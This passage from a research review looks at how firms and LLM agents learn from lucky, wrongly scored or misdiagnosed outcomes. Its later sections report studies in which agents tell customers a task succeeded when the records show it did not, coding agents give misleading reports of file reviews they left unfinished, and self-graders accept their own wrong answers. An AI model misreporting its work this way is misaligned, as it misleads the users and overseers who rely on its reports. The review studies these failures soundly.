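Later work has challenged other parts of the QWERTY story. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory study in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty rounds of competition, they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a large head start. So a head start does not guarantee lock-in, although players in a laboratory may find it easier to switch than an industry does. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY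 was a deliberate and creative design. The keyboard is at best a doubtful example of an inferior routine, but the arithmetic of the competency trap does not depend on it.

### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can also keep a learner away from a good option, through the hot stove effect. The review chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of people who avoid a restaurant after a poor experience there. Denrell and March (2001) named the effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to a cat that is burned once and then avoids cold stoves too, as Fujikawa explains in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*.

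Suppose an option yields +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it a second time only after a gain, and estimates its value by averaging the results.

| Results | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then no further trial | 1/2 | −1 |
| Gain, then loss | 1/4 | 0 |
| Gain, then gain | 1/4 | +1 |

The average estimate is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25. If everyone tried the option twice, the average would be 0. The difference comes from the learners who lose at first and stop. Half of them would have won on a second try and raised their estimate from −1 to 0. Learners who win at first do try again, and half of them lower their estimate from 1 to 0.

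The bias doesn't require learners to stop completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that it also occurs when they merely take fewer samples after a bad start. Let *u* be the true average, *x̄*₁ the average of the first *k* results, and *n* the number of results collected afterwards. The later results are correct on average, so the expected error that remains in the final estimate is

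(*x̄*₁ − *u*) × *k*/(*k* + *n*).

If a good start leads to more further samples than a bad one, overestimates shrink more than underestimates, and the final estimate is too low on average. With two early results, for example, ten further samples reduce an early error to a sixth of its size, while one further sample reduces it only to two-thirds.

Denrell calculates the effect for payoffs that follow a bell curve around 0. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. With a standard deviation of 1, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below 0. With a standard deviation of 5, the average is −0.705. The bias is larger for riskier options, so learners may come to avoid risk without disliking it. Denrell and March found a bias against both new and risky options, which was weaker when learners adapted more slowly or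 less precisely.

Better statistics only partly solve the problem. A learner who uses Bayes' rule gives less weight to small samples, and Denrell shows that such learners' beliefs are correct on average. But when payoffs and initial beliefs both follow bell curves, most of these learners still end up with estimates that are too low, offset by a minority whose estimates are too high.

Both the hot stove effect and the competency trap leave an alternative untried, but for different reasons. The hot stove effect begins with a failure, and the learner's estimate is wrong because it is based on too little data. The competency trap begins with success at something else, and the firm can be right about how B performs today but lacks practice with it. Another firm's records could therefore correct a hot stove error immediately. In a competency trap, the firm could learn B's potential from those records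 but would still have to go through the early, poor attempts. The two can also combine. A firm that tries B once and gets a result of 30 may not know whether B is a bad routine, an unfamiliar one or a good one that had bad luck.

### Evidence that success leads to persistence

Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, studied firms whose environment suddenly changed. They compared 25 American airlines in the five years before and after deregulation in 1978, and did the same for 125 trucking companies around deregulation in 1980. They measured past success by return on sales (profit as a share of sales) relative to the industry median. They measured persistence by how little seven financial and operating ratios varied after deregulation. For trucking companies, the ratios included average load and length of haul.

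More successful firms changed less. An increase of one standard deviation in past success was associated with an increase in persistence of 0.83 standard deviations among airlines and 0.24 among trucking companies. Greater persistence was associated with a larger fall in performance after deregulation (−0.82 for airlines and −0.13 for trucking companies), though the trucking result was only borderline statistically significant.

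Greve (2003), drawing on studies including one of Japanese shipbuilders, reports a pattern consistent with this link between success and persistence: high-performing organizations quickly reduce their rate of change, while low performers increase theirs only slowly.

The evidence that persistence hurt performance is weaker. Regression to the mean alone would tend to lower the results of the most successful firms, and those were also the firms that persisted. Audia and colleagues did not control for past success when they estimated the effect of persistence on the change in performance. Their reported correlations allow a rough check that leaves out their other controls. Holding past success constant shrinks the correlation between persistence and the change in performance from −0.12 to about −0.01 in trucking and from −0.39 to about −0.21 among airlines. With only 25 airlines, −0.21 could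 easily be due to chance.

Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 168 final-year university students each managed a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds. For the first eight rounds, the best strategy was to enter new markets and spend heavily on network capacity, sales staff and advertising. Then the simulated government removed regional barriers and growth slowed. After that, price cuts and alliances worked better, while extra advertising and sales staff brought in fewer customers than before. The experimenters randomly assigned students different amounts of advice at the start, which produced low, moderate or high success in the early rounds.

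Students with more early success stuck more closely to the old strategy (a standardized effect of 0.40), and those who stuck to it lost more profit (−0.74). Most of them seem to have noticed the change. When they were asked whether the regulator had made decisions that affected the whole industry, their answers averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Successful students set higher goals, had more confidence in the old strategy, and bought less information from executives who had criticized their company's founder. After the analysis controlled for these and similar factors, the remaining effect of success on persistence was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

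Random assignment makes this better evidence than the industry data, but success was not the only difference between the groups. The successful students had also received more detailed advice about the strategy that worked early on, so some may have persisted because they trusted the advice. The loss of profit was large partly because the simulation was designed to make the old strategy less effective. The experiment is also better evidence about confidence than about competence. The students' beliefs and goals appear to have trapped them, whereas the firm in the model above can be trapped without any false beliefs.

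### When it makes sense to stay

Persistence is often the right choice. If the firm in the model switches to B at the start, it loses 20 on the first use, 12 on the second and 5.6 on the third, compared with staying with A. Its total gain becomes positive only on the ninth use, so a firm that expects to do the job eight times or fewer should stay with A. If A has already reached its ceiling, the total gain from switching becomes positive only on the twelfth use, so staying with A can be a mistake at first but sensible later.

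The firm also cannot know in advance that B will improve. Suppose only one new routine in five resembles B, while the others stay at 30 however often the firm uses them. Suppose also that a single use reveals which kind a routine is, and that the firm returns to A if the routine won't improve. Trying an unknown routine at the start is then worthwhile on average only if the firm will do the job at least sixteen times. Similar reasoning applies to the hot stove effect. Denrell points out that it would be foolish to keep sampling an option that early trials show to be much worse than the others. Dropping such options avoids many bad ones, though it also means rejecting some that don't deserve it.

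Audia and colleagues note that stability also makes causes easier to identify. A stable firm can also leave exploration to its competitors and copy what works, as long as some of them keep exploring.

How much a firm should value reliability depends on what it needs to achieve. Suppose a familiar routine produces results around 60 with a standard deviation of 2, and a new one produces results around 55 with a standard deviation of 10. If the firm needs at least 50 to survive, the familiar routine will almost certainly be enough, while the new one fails about three times in ten. If only a result above 70 wins the contract, the familiar routine has practically no chance and the new one succeeds about once in fifteen attempts. Levinthal and March make the same point about competition among many firms, where doing the usual thing well is rarely enough to finish first.

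## Do agents learn from outcomes that were lucky or wrongly scored?

A correctly scored outcome can mislead an agent if it was due to luck, as when a sound choice fails because a server was down. A wrong score can also mislead an agent, as when the agent records a success on a task it never finished. Organizations face both problems, but outsiders can rarely tell which of their results were due to luck. Researchers studying agents can control which attempts are lucky or unlucky, and can check a recorded success against the right answer.

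### Outcome bias in people

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) studied outcome bias, which occurs when people let a result change their opinion of a decision although the result is no evidence of the decision's quality. In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case involved a physician who went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students knew the risk in both versions of the case, but their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70 points.

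Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of a case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one result. The gap in ratings between good and bad results was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the patient or the physician had decided. It was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that the result should not count.

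Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may show that the decision-maker knew less than we assumed, and may improve an estimate for next time. For example, drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps you estimate its share of red cards, but drawing with replacement from an ordinary deck does not, because you already know that half are red. Whether an agent should learn from one failure therefore depends on how much it already knows about what failed.

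### An experiment with assigned luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance result can affect the lesson an agent draws and change its next decision. The experiment used 256 invented worlds, each with a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, that an agent can do with either of two tools. A log gives each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The tools cost the same.

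In a printed example, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). One more failure would leave the better tool at 202 of 241, still 84%, and it would take 95 failures in a row to bring its record below the other tool's. A tool with this record fails about one run in six, so a single failure is no surprise. One failure would justify switching tools only if failures came in clusters, so that the better tool had more than a 40% chance of failing again right after a failure. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which ruled this out.

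Each trial began with a scripted run in which an agent read the log, called one of the tools and got either a success or a temporary error. Nakayashiki chose the tool and assigned the result, so the same decision appeared once with good luck and once with bad luck. A model then read the run and wrote a lesson, using the separate instructions for successes and failures that Ouyang and colleagues released with ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous run's result and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the protocol and analysis plan before running any trials.

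The memory item could be the lesson from that run, the lesson the model had written from the opposite result, or a true but irrelevant fact. The fresh session already had the log and the previous result, so the lesson gave it no new evidence about the tools. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool, averaged over all eleven.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant fact |
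|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

When the better tool failed by chance, models that had the lesson from that failure switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Without the lesson, they almost never switched. Nakayashiki's main measure also subtracts the small effect that a failure has on a model given an irrelevant fact, which gives (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

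The lesson had this effect only when combined with the reported failure. When the same models read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. The experiment had no control in which the memory item repeated the failure as a plain fact without advice, so some of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

The effect was 4.2 points in the worlds whose log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points in the others. Only the first figure measures clear errors, because without that statement a careful person might suspect a continuing fault and switch. That suspicion can't fully explain the second figure, because models with an irrelevant fact in memory had the same reason for it and hardly ever switched.

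### What the lessons contained

The printed examples suggest how a lesson could change an agent's choice. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent whose first backup tool fails should immediately try the other one in the same run. This advice is sensible and does not imply that the other tool is better. But in the fresh session, the model applied it to the next run and began with the worse tool. It reasoned that the better tool had just failed and that the stored guidance was to fall back to the alternative, even though it also mentioned that failures were independent.

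After one chance failure, Grok 4.7 wrote a lesson that was itself wrong. It warned against choosing a tool by its long-run average and added, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." In its next session, it chose a tool with 119 successes in 180 runs over one with 155. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the choice had been sound and that about one failure in eight runs was to be expected.

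These are single cases, and Nakayashiki did not count how often lessons took each form. The harmful lessons were not simply those that named the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons from these failures but never chose it afterwards, and Grok 4.7 never named it but still switched to it in about a tenth of cases.

### Failure misled the models more than success

A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. Models with the lesson from that success chose the worse tool again in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for models with an irrelevant fact, and the main measure was 0.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect. It chose the worse tool again 8 times in 256 worlds with the lesson, and never with the irrelevant fact.

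The asymmetry is closer to the hot stove effect, in which a bad result keeps a learner away from a good option, than to superstition learned from success. The resemblance is only partial. In the hot stove effect the learner has too little data, whereas these models had a log of at least 180 runs for each tool and sometimes followed a lesson instead. The experiment also ended after one choice, so it cannot show whether a model that had switched would have kept avoiding the better tool.

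The wording of ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the asymmetry. After a failure, the writer must "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed", and the released code also asks for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". Both requests imply that the run contained something to correct. If the run failed only because a server was briefly unavailable, there is no strategy to extract, but the instructions don't give the writer the option of leaving things as they are. When the worse tool succeeds by luck, however, the log contains evidence against giving the tool the credit.

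Nakayashiki did not test this explanation, and another difference between the scripts could matter. The agent that chose the better tool said it did so because the tool was reliable. The agent that chose the worse tool gave no reason, so a writer looking for a strategy in that script had little to praise.

### Two changed instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two variants of the writing instruction. One added three sentences that told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, pointed out that a single outcome does not show whether a decision was right, and told the writer to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and allowed the writer to state that nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of choices that went to the worse tool after the better one failed by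 chance.

| Model | Original instruction | Added note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
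| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The effect varies so much between models that the average describes few of them. Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro account for just over half of the total effect, and three models never chose the worse tool after these failures. Each model read its own lessons, so the experiment cannot show whether the resistant models wrote better lessons or were better at ignoring bad ones.

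Both variants reduced the average. The neutral instruction reduced it more, but it had neutral wording and also added the option to change nothing, so Nakayashiki cannot say which of these caused the reduction. Neither variant clearly helped Mistral Large 4. A lesson this model wrote under the added note may show why. It recommended switching tools immediately after an error, even if the first tool had the better record. Under the note, a model has to judge whether the original decision was sound, but it can agree that it was and still give advice about recovery that the next session misapplies.

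The test also favours caution. The better tool remained better in every world, so a writer that always recommended no change would have scored perfectly. In real use, a failure sometimes means that a tool has broken or a website has changed, and a writer that ignored such failures would miss this. A proper test of either instruction should include both failures that call for a change and failures that don't.

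Developers cannot find this weakness just by checking whether a model obeys bad instructions in its memory. Nakayashiki also planted an order to call the worse tool first, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, yet both were misled by lessons they had written themselves. Those lessons included an explanation, which may have made them more persuasive.

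It is unclear how far the results apply to working agents. The models read one lesson once, in an invented world with two tools, and named a tool without running it. A real agent retrieves several lessons, which might correct one another or repeat the same mistake. It often has no reliable log to compare them with, so a false lesson could do more damage than it did here. Still, the experiment shows that a chance failure can influence the next decision through a written lesson, even when the same prompt contains the evidence against that lesson.

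### When agents score themselves

The results in Nakayashiki's experiment were at least correct, but outside benchmarks an agent often has no test to consult and must decide for itself whether it succeeded. In ReasoningBank, the agent's own model judges success from the user's request, the list of actions, the final web page and the agent's reply to the user. Ouyang and colleagues found that 72.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments on WebArena's shopping tasks matched the true results.

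Overall accuracy does not reveal how many false successes end up in the memory store, because that also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let *p* be the share of attempts that really succeed, *s* the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it accepts. The share of stored successes that are false is then

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of real successes and 20% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, out of 1,000 attempts the judge accepts 475 real successes and 100 failures, so 17% of the stored successes are actually failures. If the agent succeeds a fifth of the time, the judge accepts 190 real successes and 160 failures, so 46% are actually failures.

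| The agent really succeeds in | False share of stored successes | False share of stored failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of attempts | 5% | 20% |
| 50% of attempts | 17% | 6% |
| 20% of attempts | 46% | 2% |

The judge is the same in every row. In the last row, it scores about 83% of all attempts correctly, but nearly half of the methods that the agent stores as successful did not work. Stored successes are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where the agent most needs guidance. On easy tasks, the stored failures are less reliable than the stored successes. One in five of these failures was really a success, and a model that has to explain why a successful run failed may invent a mistake.

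### How often agents report false success

An agent's own account of its work is one source of such errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted cases of false success, in which an agent reports completing a task but the records show that it did not. In one typical case, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

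Advani examined 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, the customer service benchmark, by models from eight families including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found 1,730 failures. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". The method is crude, but it agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failures and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 44%. The rest were unclear.

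Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. False claims may be rare in telecom because the simulated customer can also operate the system and see whether, for example, a phone works again. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain of this kind and may differ from the others in other ways. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but in these cases its reasoning consisted mostly of arguments that the action should have worked, without checks of whether it had.

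These are percentages of failed runs. The agents in this collection succeeded in 82% of all runs, so if a memory store had accepted every claim of success, only about 7% of its entries would have been false. A less capable agent that claimed success after failed runs equally often would store many more false entries.

A second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, such as email, payments and music, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure covers only older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani also left out two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, and including them would have raised the figure.

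More recent evidence comes from coding agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file unopened. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) shows that an agent can also be wrong without inventing anything. In one example, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported that it was done. Every step it checked had succeeded, but the task was unfinished because the agent had uploaded the work to a different place from the one that the requested change used.

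### Why a second model may not catch the error

Having another model judge the run appears to be a weak remedy. Advani tested five models as judges, with five different prompts, on a sample of the tau2-bench runs. He measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. The best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Giving the judges the full specification of the task did not help.

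The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated runs with confident closing language as more complete, whatever had happened, and their best result came from a prompt that removed the closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If people checked the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge.

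This test is hard for a judge because it contains only failures in which the agent sounded successful, and leaves out those the agent admitted, which are easy to recognize. A judge would do better on an ordinary mix of both kinds, but the failures a judge misses are the ones that enter a memory store as successes.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found a related problem when models answered factual questions and then graded their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The procedure for checking answers differed between the models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

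Because the questions were hard, the arithmetic above predicts that many of the stored answers would be wrong. In one collection of 300 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, the model accepted 144, of which only 15 were correct. It therefore accepted at least 45% of its wrong answers, well above the 31% reported elsewhere. Asadolahi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They then had other models regrade the same answers. The original self-grades correlated with the truth at 0.22. Grades from GPT-5.4 reached 0.29, while the average grade of three models reached only 0.20. The three models shared many mistakes, so averaging did not remove them. A checker that looked up outside evidence reached 0.76, so a different source of information helped much more than a more capable judge. Zollo's bank managers may have had the same difficulty when they rated their own mergers.

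### What false scores do to later decisions

A false score can affect an agent in two ways. Some systems are more likely to retrieve memories with high scores. If the chance of choosing a memory is proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is its score and *T* controls how strongly the system favours high scores, then raising a wrong memory's score from 0 to 1 multiplies its weight by *e*^(1/*T*), or about 7.4 when *T* = 0.5. Other systems ignore the score during retrieval but show it to the agent, which may then trust a wrong example because it is labelled "success".

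Asadolahi and colleagues tested the second arrangement on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that a model has to turn into database queries. For each question, the agent saw the four most similar earlier questions, along with the queries it had written for them and the grades it had given those queries. It then wrote a new query, graded it and stored it. When grading its own work, the agent accepted 90% of correct queries and 76% of wrong ones, and 42% of the queries stored as successes were actually wrong.

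Asadolahi and colleagues argue that such errors compound, because false successes lead the agent to make more mistakes and its lenient grading turns these into more false successes. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved examples was a false success and on 61% when all of them were. They model the error rate as about 0.32 + 0.38*p*, where *p* is the share of stored successes that are false. Combined with the leniency of the agent's grading, this formula predicts that *p* will settle at 45%, close to the observed 42%. If false successes had no effect and the error rate stayed at 32%, *p* would be only 28%.

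The 32% figure is probably the wrong baseline for this comparison. Questions with clean examples may be easier, because a database that confuses the model will cause failures on both the old questions and the new one. The pattern also appears within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but those levels are broad. An agent with no memory failed on 47.6% of the questions. If the same grader had judged its queries, about 43% of the accepted ones would have been wrong even without feedback from memory, so the grader's leniency is enough to explain the observed pattern.

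Their intervention is better evidence that false scores do harm. They built a version of the agent that removed the "success" label from stored queries that crashed, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or filtered on a name that was not in the question and had perhaps come from an earlier example. About 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with memory that used its own labels, and 56.9% with the corrected labels. The gain from correcting the labels was 1.9 points with the questions in one order and 3.9 points in another.

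So this agent did slightly better with a store in which two-fifths of the successes were false than with no store. Ouyang and colleagues also found that ReasoningBank works despite some wrong verdicts. They replaced its judge's verdicts with the true results and reversed some at random. The agent did best with no errors, but its success rate was similar whether 10% or 30% of the verdicts were wrong. A lesson from a wrongly labelled episode can evidently still contain something useful, as the lesson about the mug and the lamp did despite its doubtful diagnosis.

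However, random errors are probably the least harmful kind. A judge that mislabels one episode by accident will usually label the next similar episode correctly, so the agent will have at least one sound lesson to draw on. Real judges make the same mistake repeatedly. If an agent often fails to save a form, and its judge counts a completed form as saved, the agent will store the same false success each time it fails to save.

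## Do agents blame the wrong cause for a failure?

An agent can correctly record that it failed and still misunderstand why. Reflexion's lesson about the mug and the desk lamp probably gave the wrong cause, but it helped anyway because it included the lamp's location. A wrong explanation without any useful information could spoil every later attempt.

### The mug that became a tomato

Dixit and colleagues looked for such explanations in the published Reflexion logs. In these logs, an agent running on gpt-3.5-turbo made up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. It failed at least once and wrote a lesson on 50 of them.

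They first measured the agent's repetition rate, which is the share of lessons, after the first, that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five lessons and two of the last four are near copies, the rate is 0.5. The rate was at least 0.5 on 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent needed 7.6 attempts on average to solve these and 1.5 to solve the others. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because an agent that succeeds after one lesson cannot repeat it.

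Dixit and colleagues then checked the 121 lessons from the 16 tasks and found that none named the object the agent had to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 lessons concerned a tomato and a microwave. They report that the agent kept pursuing this false task even though ALFWorld restated the correct one at the start of every attempt.

Agents sometimes follow their memory over better evidence. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's stored examples happened to link the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent then doubled its answer to a new question and gave 122, although it identified 61 as the correct answer.

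Still, it is surprising that none of the 121 lessons mentioned the correct object. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each game's folder. If the games were numbered differently in the folders and the old logs, correct lessons about a tomato would look like false lessons about a mug. Dixit and colleagues report no check for this. A mismatch would also explain how the agent could solve tasks whose object its lessons never mentioned.

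### Did the lessons cause the failures?

When an agent records a false lesson and keeps failing, the lesson may be the cause, or the task may be too hard for the model. To find out which, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the memory emptied before every attempt and a limit of ten attempts. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, where it had previously needed seven and eight, and failed the other 14. They conclude that the lessons had harmed the agent's performance on those two tasks and that the other 14 were beyond the model's ability.

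Both conclusions are weakly supported. In the original run, the agent's memory was also empty on its first attempt at those two tasks, and it failed. The absence of lessons therefore cannot explain why the rerun succeeded on the first attempt. Random variation in the model's output or a difference in the model or set-up could explain it. The lessons may still have prolonged the original failures, but one rerun of each task is not enough to show that.

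The paper's results table counts none of the 16 tasks as solved, yet it lists original solving times of 2 to 14 attempts for all of them. If those times are right, the original agent solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks within ten attempts while its memory contained the supposedly false lessons. In that case, the lessons may have helped, or the rerun may have been harder. A better test would run each task many times from the same starting point, with and without the stored lessons.

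### Does vague feedback produce false lessons?

Dixit and colleagues attribute the false lessons to feedback that shows only whether an attempt succeeded or failed. Many explanations fit such feedback, and the model writes down a plausible one. The unit tests in HumanEval give more specific feedback, so lessons about code should be more accurate.

The pattern across benchmarks fits this account only loosely. The repetition rate was at least 0.5 in 82% of the tasks that needed lessons in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 32% in ALFWorld and 17% in HumanEval. Over half of the repetitive WebShop lessons described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which customer requirement the item failed to meet. But shopping and programming differ in many ways besides their feedback, and the difference between ALFWorld (16 of 50 tasks) and HumanEval (4 of 23) could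 easily be due to chance.

A fourth benchmark, the question-answering test HotpotQA, doesn't help, because Dixit and colleagues instead counted the questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts. They also report that the agent corrected 5.9% of its wrong answers from one attempt to the next, and contrast this with 64% in ALFWorld and 83% in WebShop. But those last two figures match the repetition rates for those benchmarks, where a higher number means that the agent learned less.

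They also tried to supply the missing detail with a program that searched each failed trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent repeated. The program listed these in the prompt for the next lesson, along with the task. The share of lessons that named the correct object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the prompt restated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so better naming is weak evidence of better diagnosis.

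The agent solved three of the 16 tasks with this prompt, one more than with an empty memory. The additional task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. For three attempts, the agent had followed a search plan that suited a different room. After the prompt listed the action that had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and completed the task.

The same method produced no clear gain on HumanEval. Dixit and colleagues gave the agent the failing test and the type of error for four problems on which its lessons had been repetitive. It solved two of the four both before and after the change, gaining one and losing one. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and so wrote no lessons about them. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

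A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the correct object in all 142 of its lessons even without the extra feedback. It still solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its repetition rate was 0.53. Mistaking a mug for a tomato therefore seems to be either a weakness of an older model or an error in the analysis, but the newer model still repeats unhelpful lessons.

The definition of a false lesson is also too crude to settle whether agents blame the wrong cause. Dixit and colleagues count a lesson as false if it doesn't name the target object, so "search the drawers before the shelves" would be false even if it were good advice. A lesson that names the object but blames the wrong action would pass, and they acknowledge that their check misses such errors.

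### Diagnosis by newer models

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) describes a clearer case with a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3. The paper's system can return an ALFWorld game to an earlier state while the agent keeps its lessons. The agent had to clean a cloth and put it on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel by mistake. It could carry only one thing, so it could not pick up the right cloth when it found it later. It also could not clean the towel at the sink. Each time, the game displayed only a message that nothing had happened.

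The agent concluded that the sink could not clean things, although other runs in the same experiment included 80 successful cleanings at a sink. It also recorded that picking up the cloth was impossible. When the system returned to an earlier state for the fourth time, the agent's hands were empty again, and it immediately took the towel. By the time it ran out of steps, it had tried to clean the towel eight times.

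Yu and colleagues argue that the false lessons reproduced the failure. The lessons did discourage the agent from taking the cloth, but the agent had also chosen the towel on its first attempt, before it had any lessons. Yu and colleagues selected the case to illustrate a weakness and allowed extra steps, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. It does support the idea that vague feedback leads to false lessons, since the game gave the same reply whether an object was unusable or the agent's hand was full.

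An agent can also keep a wrong explanation after it succeeds. In another of their cases, an agent tried to pick up a battery that was in a different room. The game returned a message that it recognized no such action, and the agent stored a lesson about using the correct syntax. The system then returned the agent to the room with the battery, where the identical command worked. The success could easily seem to confirm the lesson about syntax, as happens in superstitious learning. A wrong explanation may even keep an agent from correcting its original mistake. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent attempts a prohibited payment and blames the order of its steps when the payment is rejected.

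Larger tests suggest that finding the cause of a failure is difficult even for recent models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models the logs of failed runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 found it in 43% to 52% of short logs, which averaged nine steps, but in only 25% to 39% of long logs, which averaged 29. Judging from the percentages, there were 28 long logs, too few to rank the models.

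Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the decisive step is often ambiguous and can require expert knowledge to label. If an agent chooses the wrong tool and later ignores a warning about it, either step could count as the cause.

Knowing which step failed may also not be enough to identify the cause. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B on 1,821 annotated episodes from six kinds of task. Both models correctly judged whether an episode contained a failure about 94% of the time, but in fewer than 30% of episodes they also found the right steps and explained the cause.

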